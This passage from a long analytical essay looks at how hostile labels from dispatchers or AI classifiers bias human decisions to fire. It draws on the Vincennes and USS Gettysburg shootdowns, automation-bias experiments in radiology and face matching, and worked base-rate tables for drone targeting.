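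Either mix-up could have started the error without any distortion of the evidence. Expectation may have mattered more afterwards, because the crew feared a diving F-14 and nobody checked the report of one. Three other crew members shared the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had reached it independently. The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, so it diagnosed scenario fulfillment in hindsight, and Fogarty said only that such distortion "may have played a major role".

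Crowe repeated the report of a descent in the first official account, telling the public that the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether Rogers would have fired anyway

The three senior officers disagreed about how much the false information mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 identification the aircraft would have remained an assumed hostile, because it had left a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight at the ship and didn't answer warnings. He thought the crew would probably have acted the same way in the time they had. He also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, while Crist thought it might have been. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from his combat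 system.

Crowe's argument excuses the F-14 label by relying on the earlier default label, "assumed hostile". If Rogers had to treat any assumed hostile as he would an F-14, then his decision depended on the default label, which was not based on any evidence about this aircraft. Crowe's other points have some merit, but an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas for Dubai could also fly towards the ship and miss a radio warning. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the distress frequency.

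The closest comparison is the frigate USS Sides, which was about 18 miles away. Her captain, David Carlson, saw on his own radar that the aircraft was climbing and judged it to be an airliner. He did not transmit this because he assumed that the Vincennes had a better picture from its Aegis system. The radar data were evidently enough for a crew to identify the aircraft correctly. But Carlson was not in the gun battle and did not have to decide whether to fire, so his judgement cannot show what Rogers would have done without the label.

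### A correction that came too late

A similar misidentification occurred in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 jets and shot one down. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile launched by the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the carrier group had already shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones that day.

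The group's legal officer was the first outside the cruiser to notice that something was wrong. He saw "blue tracks", the usual marking for friendly forces, on a contact that others had been treating as a missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but nobody gave orders. The Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt cease-fire might not have saved the first jet. A cease-fire would have mattered for a third jet, which the ship had also targeted as a possible threat but did not fire at.

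Fogarty found that Rogers acted prudently on the information he was given. The Gettysburg investigators, however, concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it, according to Task & Purpose.

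## Whether a machine's hostile label would act in the same way

Too much else went wrong in the Vincennes and Gettysburg incidents to tell how much a label contributed to the shootings. The table lists the main experiments and how each warning affected mistakes about harmless targets.

| Experiment | Source of the warning | Reliability: stated / true | When it came | Time to look | Participants | Mistakes about harmless targets |
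|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor, first experiment | Dispatcher | Nothing / right half the time | Before the image | A fraction of a second | 306 officers | 28% shot with no update, 62% after "gun" |
| Johnson and colleagues, Study 3 | Line of text | "Generally" correct / 75% | Before the image | 0.65 seconds | About 50 officers | 13% shot without the warning, 22% with it |
| Mitchell and Flin | Briefing | General threat, so no figure applies | Before the image | A simulated encounter | British firearms officers | No significant effect on shooting |
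| Gardony and colleagues | Gauge above the target | Improved as the figure approached | With the image | 3.3 seconds on average | 29 soldiers | 10% of distant friends called enemies with a plain box, 29% to 39% with a gauge (estimates) |
| Holbrook and colleagues, experiment 1 | Robot | "Could make mistakes" / right half the time | After a first answer | 0.65 seconds, then from memory | 135 students | 28% of civilians called enemies at first, 61% after the robot said "enemy" (estimates) |
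| Kahn and colleagues | Algorithm or analyst | Well tested or still in training / right half the time | After a first answer | 7 or 10 seconds | 236 cadets | Followed the algorithm's wrong advice in about 8% of easier rounds, in either direction |

The large effects occurred where people had little evidence of their own, because the object appeared only for an instant or they were relying on a fading memory. The effects do not correspond to whether the warning came from a person or a machine. The cadets, who could check the aircraft against a guide, rarely followed bad advice. These experiments differ in so many ways that this pattern is only suggestive.

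### A label that comes before the image

None of these experiments showed supervisors a machine's hostile label before they saw the person, then asked them to approve or refuse an attack. A simple experiment could test this. Participants would watch short drone videos of people who are armed or harmless and decide whether to approve an attack. A random third would see a hostile label before some of the videos. Another third would see the same labels only after giving a first answer, and the rest would see none. The experiment could also present the same labels as a human analyst's, for comparison.

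If supervisors wrongly approved 20% of attacks in one group and 30% in another, and each made one decision, the experiment would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each person make several decisions would reduce that number and let researchers fit a drift diffusion model.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched the view from a drone flying over a dark landscape. When an object came into view, a frame appeared around it, red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". They knew that the AI was imperfect and that the final judgement was theirs.

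In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time.

| AI label | Accuracy when the label was right | Accuracy when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 78% reliable | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Delayed, 90% reliable | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Participants rejected about half of the wrong immediate labels, so "blind compliance", Baker and colleagues' term for the response, is too strong. Someone who always followed a wrong label in a task with two answers would score 0%. The immediate label still reduced accuracy more than the delayed one did. The delayed label was more reliable, which should have given people more reason to follow it, so timing is a plausible cause of the difference.

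The delay may have worked in a very simple way, though. Some participants probably answered before the colour appeared, so it could not have misled them. Others may have hesitated until time ran out, and late answers did not count. The methods section also describes the blocks inconsistently, in one place as differing in the AI's timing and in another as differing in workload. Participants did not have to decide whether to attack, and the results do not separate harmless objects framed in red from targets framed in blue. The study makes it more likely that an early hostile label would be harmful, but it cannot be used to estimate how many more unarmed people a supervisor would agree to attack.

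### Wrong suggestions on medical images

Radiologists may also see a machine's opinion while they look for signs of danger in an image, and their mistakes can harm someone else. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

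| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the medical equivalent of a false hostile label. Their average bias score for such cases was 4.0, compared with 1.2 for very experienced readers.

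The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the benefit of right ones. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not read the mammograms without AI. If they would have rated 60% correctly on their own, the right suggestions would have added about 20 points and the wrong ones would have taken away 15 to 40. A rating on a scale with several steps is also easier to sway than a decision about whether a person is armed, since a radiologist can move one step without abandoning their whole view of the image.

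*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, has the missing comparison, since its nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and among the very experienced it stayed at 63%. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so it is far from certain that the very experienced readers were unaffected, but the pattern matches the one in Dratsch's study.

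A machine's false alarms can be harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. But readers cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone.

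One reason may be that the tool gave each mark a score. In a published example, a healthy mammogram carried three marks with scores of 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did when they could see the marks. A low score may reassure a reader who was already suspicious. The label "hostile" without a score has no such effect, which is a reason to prefer labels that show uncertainty, like the reliability displays tested in Canada. The readers may also have done better because they were seeing the cases for the second time.

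The missed cancers suggest that a system labelling some people hostile may also make supervisors less watchful towards everyone else. The mammogram readers looked less at cancers that the software had left unmarked, and Johnson's students were likewise slower to recognise a gun when they had received no warning.

### Showing the label before or after a first reading

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested whether it matters if people see an AI's output before or after making their own judgment. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight first recorded a provisional diagnosis, then saw the output and could revise their diagnosis.

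The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and added a red triangle if the score was 60% or more. An X-ray looks much the same whether the AI is 59% or 60% confident, so a jump at 60% shows the effect of the triangle.

| AI's confidence | Red triangle | Finding reported, AI shown with the X-ray | Finding reported, AI shown after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% | No | 20% | 25% |
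| 60% to 65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

The triangle was associated with a rise of 28 points when it was visible from the start and 15 points when it appeared later. Both groups could also see the percentage, so the categorical label affected radiologists beyond the number behind it. A screen that turns a 60% estimate into the word "hostile" might well have the same effect.

The timing of the AI's output mattered much less for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, the radiologists reported it 67% of the time with early output and 65% with late output. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the urgent diagnoses. If the same is true of a supervisor deciding whether to kill someone, an early label may influence that decision less than these averages imply. However, they made this comparison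 only after seeing the results, and most of the radiologists had minutes to read each image.

Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis rarely changed it, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Holbrook's students reversed more than half of their identifications after a robot that gave random answers contradicted them. The radiologists were experts who could still see the image, while the students were relying on memory.

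A face-matching experiment had nearly the opposite result. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), 86 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man. They saw the output of a real algorithm, which was right 92.5% of the time, either alongside the faces or only after they had given a first answer that contradicted it. The next table converts the published shares of all decisions into error rates.

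| | Errors when the AI was right | Errors when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, before any advice | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Final answers, advice shown with the faces | 6.0% | 28% |
| Final answers, advice shown after a contradicting answer | 4.3% | 38% |

Advice given after a first answer prevented more mistakes when the AI was right and caused more when it was wrong. Kokje and colleagues point out that late advice looks better without the cases where the first answer already matched the AI's mistake. The full comparison is fairer, though, because leaving out those cases removes people's own errors from only one condition. That comparison rests on only nine pairs of faces that the algorithm got wrong.

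The participants knew that advice would appear only if they disagreed with the AI, so any advice they saw challenged their first judgement. They deferred to the AI in 44% of cases. Together, the two studies suggest that asking for a first judgement mainly protects people who trust their own reading.

In both studies the AI's output came with the image or after it, so neither matches a dispatch message, which comes beforehand. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that an AI could shift a radiologist's threshold without marking any image, by sorting scans in advance so that some batches contain more cancers. A supervisor who sees only people a machine has picked out would be in a similar position, but this is still a hypothesis.

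### The same advice from a machine and from people

In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) at Lancaster University tested whether people follow guidance more readily when they think it comes from AI. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Guidance appeared with each face and was right half the time. Half of the participants read guidance attributed to an algorithm. The others read the same guidance attributed to "100 humans with expertise in facial recognition", according to Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making*.

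Participants agreed with the AI on 48.4 of the 80 faces and with the human experts on 46.9, a difference of about 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 4. When the guidance was wrong, participants followed it 45% of the time if it came from the AI and 42% if it came from the experts. Their accuracy was 66% with the AI's guidance and 67% with the experts'.

The university's news item leads with a different finding. Among people who had AI guidance, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but this was not so among people who had human guidance. The finding is a reason to expect a machine's label to influence some supervisors more than others, but not to expect it to have more influence than a human's label on average.

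Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey also found no consistent advantage for machine advice. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Howard and colleagues in which people said they trusted an algorithm's judgement of faces more than a person's, yet performed about equally well with either. The word "AI" on its own probably makes little difference. But the Lancaster comparison was with a hundred experts, whereas a police dispatcher usually passes on the report of one frightened caller. People may trust a machine about as much as a group of experts and still trust it more than a single caller.

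### Reasons to expect a weaker effect

A supervisor often has longer than half a second, and Johnson's results suggest that a longer look would correct many mistakes. But in the X-ray study, the red triangle influenced radiologists even though they spent about three minutes per image on average. Extra time helps if the view improves or the person moves his hands into sight, but looking at the same few blurred pixels for two minutes helps very little.

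A supervisor watching a drone's video is also in no personal danger. An officer who waits too long may die, which gives him a reason to fire on weak evidence. The supervisor does not have that reason, though he may still fear for soldiers near the target or fear blame for letting an attacker go. But nobody in the experiments was in danger either, and the warnings still influenced them, so the effect probably does not depend on personal danger.

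Supervisors can also learn a classifier's error rates in advance, and knowing these rates helped participants in the Canadian experiments rely on an identification aid appropriately. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Kokje and colleagues also cite a face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people used an AI's judgements despite instructions to ignore them.

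Expertise should also help. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, in studies of experts doing familiar work than in studies of online workers. A trained supervisor has far more reason than an online worker to check the advice carefully, provided he is judging the kind of image he was trained on.

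### Reasons to expect a stronger one

Taylor's officers each heard one message, whereas a supervisor might see hundreds of labels in a shift, most of them right, and come to rely on them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. In another face-matching study that Kokje and colleagues describe, people who learned after each decision whether they had been right came to rely more on an AI that had helped them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch's study as a way to establish the system's credibility, and cautions against applying the study's error rates directly to practice.

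A supervisor could also learn from feedback to distrust a poor system, but he may not get any. A patrol officer finds out within seconds whether the man he shot had a gun, whereas after a missile strike there may be nobody on the ground to report what the dead man was carrying.

A military system has institutional authority that an experimenter's robot lacks. Commanders bought it and trained people to use it, and a supervisor who overrules it may have to explain why. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Any resulting mistakes would be the organisation's fault, whatever the operator's own biases. No experiment in the table reproduces this institutional pressure to trust the system.

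Finally, a dispatch message is over before the officer arrives, while a red box can stay around a man for as long as the supervisor watches him. If a warning affects how people interpret each new piece of evidence, as the drift diffusion model suggests, a constant reminder might keep that effect from fading. People might also stop noticing it. Baker's coloured frame stayed on the screen, but the study had no condition in which it disappeared, so the question remains open. An experiment could test this by showing the label to one group for half a second and leaving it on the screen for another.

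### When most hostile labels are false

Knowing a system's error rates does not help someone who misunderstands them. Suppose a drone films 1,000 people, of whom 5% are hostile. Its classifier detects 90% of the hostile people and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others.

| | Labelled hostile | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

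Only 45 of the 140 people labelled hostile, or about 32%, are hostile. Yet the classifier is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 90% accurate. A supervisor who watched all its output would find it nearly always right, because in most cases it correctly leaves a harmless person unlabelled.

A supervisor who misreads "90% accurate" as "90% of labelled people are hostile" would approve attacks on many more harmless people. Suppose he has a sensitivity of 2 and considers the two errors equally bad. If he knows that 32% of labelled people are hostile, his best criterion is +0.37, and he approves attacks on about 33 of the 45 hostile people and 8 of the 95 harmless ones. If he believes the share is 90%, he lowers his criterion to −1.10 and approves attacks on 44 hostile people and 51 harmless ones.

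Supervisors therefore need to know what share of hostile labels are right in the area where they are working. That share depends on the base rate, as it did for the "unknown" readings. In an area where half of the people are hostile, 90% of the hostile labels would be right.

### When the supervisor and the classifier see the same video

The example assumes that the supervisor's observation is independent of the classifier's. That assumption roughly holds for a dispatch message, because the caller saw the man from another place at another moment, and whatever misled the caller may be gone when the officer arrives. But a classifier often analyses the same video that the supervisor is watching. A shadow that makes a shovel look like a rifle can then mislead both, so the supervisor's agreement adds much less evidence than it appears to.

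Kokje and colleagues' participants gave their first answers before seeing any advice, so the AI could not have influenced them. These answers were wrong on 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right and 25.6% of those it got wrong, or 2.4 times as often. The mammography study hints at a stronger overlap between human and software errors. Readers working alone had cleared a median of only 21% of the healthy cases that the software falsely marked, though the researchers may have chosen unusually difficult cases.

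Suppose the supervisor reviewing the labels, like the classifier, recognises 90% of hostile people and mistakes 10% of harmless ones for hostile. He judges the 140 labelled people only by what he sees. The rows differ only in how often he and the classifier mistake the same harmless people for hostile.

| Overlap in mistakes | Hostile people approved for attack | Harmless people approved for attack | Share of those approved who are hostile |
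|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 10 | 81% |
| 2.4 times as likely to err where the classifier erred | 41 | 20 | 67% |
| Half of the classifier's false alarms also mislead him | 41 | 48 | 46% |
| All of them also mislead him | 41 | 95 | 30% |

With no overlap, the review removes nine in ten false labels. With complete overlap, it removes none and slightly worsens the outcome by rejecting a few true labels. The supervisor is equally skilled in every row and would do equally well in a test on a random sample of people. Testing the human and the machine separately would therefore miss the problem, so they need to be tested together on the images that the machine gets wrong.

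Adding reviewers helps less than expected if they all see the same picture and label. Baker and colleagues simulated teams by combining their participants' answers. Eight-person teams were right 99% of the time when the immediate label was right but only 74% when it was wrong. With the delayed label, they were right 100% of the time even when it was wrong. This is puzzling because if eight independent people were each right 61% of the time, a simple majority would be right only about 73% of the time. The teams gave weight to response times, and late answers may have counted as individual errors without affecting the team's vote, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers.

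The overlap is rarely complete. At Kenwood High School, district staff cancelled an alert that Omnilert's reviewers had verified. But a more reliable check would use evidence the classifier did not have, such as a second camera angle, a report from someone nearby, or what the man does in the next few minutes.

### Rated threat and the decision to shoot

A hostile label could make a supervisor think a person is more dangerous without making the supervisor more willing to attack. In *When the response does not match the threat*, Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony (2021) had participants rate how threatening people looked and decide whether to shoot them. A person's posture and whether they had a weapon strongly affected the ratings. The ratings predicted shooting extremely well across the whole range of images, but poorly when the images were ambiguous.

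Some of this may be statistical. If one man aims a rifle and another stands with empty hands, almost any measure of threat will predict who gets shot. Ambiguous people receive similar threat ratings, so there is less variation from which to predict who gets shot. Biggs and colleagues propose a different explanation, that participants faced with an ambiguous person adopted additional rules that did not depend on how threatening he seemed. For example, someone might decide never to fire without seeing a muzzle.

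A label matters most when an image is ambiguous, so researchers cannot assume that a label that raises threat ratings will also increase shooting. A firm rule could block the label's effect. The label could also become part of a rule, such as approving an attack whenever the machine labels someone "hostile" and nothing clearly contradicts it. Attacks would then increase even if the supervisor's impression of the person hardly changed. In Holbrook's experiments, when the robot said "enemy", participants changed their decisions to fire the missile about as often as they changed their identifications, so the advice did affect the final decision. Studies of hostile labels should count approved attacks, because ratings of threat or trust could miss the effect or exaggerate it.

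### Recording a judgement before the label appears

One possible safeguard is to make supervisors record what they see before the system reveals its label. The evidence is mixed. Recording a judgment first roughly halved the effect of the red triangle on veterinary radiologists, but in the face-matching experiment it led to more errors when the AI was wrong. Fogliato and colleagues cite three earlier studies with lay participants. One found less reliance on wrong advice, another found a marginal gain in accuracy, and the third found no difference.

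Letting people choose when to see an AI's advice is not clearly better than always showing it. In another of Kokje and colleagues' experiments, 80 people could choose whether to see the AI's verdict. They asked for it on 27% of trials, mostly, it seems, when they were unsure, and then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the verdict was always visible.

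How disagreements are handled may matter more than whether the supervisor judges before or after seeing the label. In the example with 1,000 people and independent mistakes, suppose an attack can go ahead only if the supervisor's first judgement and the label are both "hostile". That rule permits attacks on 41 hostile and 10 harmless people. If he can instead change his mind after seeing the label, and reverses half of his "harmless" judgements when the label is "hostile", roughly as Holbrook's students did, attacks on hostile people rise by 2 and attacks on harmless people by 43. A first judgement of "harmless" therefore protects people far better if he needs new evidence, beyond the label, to reverse it.

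This rule doesn't help when the supervisor's first judgement repeats the classifier's mistake. The agreement may even make him more confident in that judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed only their confidence after seeing AI output mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

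The supervisor also has to make the first judgement without knowing the label. If the system shows only people it has labelled hostile, the supervisor knows the label as soon as a video appears. To prevent this, the system would have to mix in people it has not labelled. At 20 seconds per person, the 140 labelled people in the example take about 47 minutes to review, and adding the same number of unlabelled people doubles that.

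A separate first judgement may add little time where the supervisor would review the same images anyway. Fogliato's radiologists took a median of 139 seconds per X-ray when they recorded a provisional diagnosis and 152 seconds when they did not, while the averages were 191 and 189 seconds. Times varied so much from person to person that the study could easily have missed a real delay. A few more seconds would hardly matter to someone who has been watching a house for an hour, but they could be decisive for a ship's crew with a missile approaching, who might have no time for a separate first judgement.

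Recording the supervisor's judgement before he sees the label would help investigators even where it doesn't change his decision. The officers in Taylor's study never mentioned the dispatch message that had doubled their rate of false shots. If the supervisor's answers before and after the label were logged, investigators could see whether he changed his mind when it appeared, without relying on his memory of why he approved the attack.
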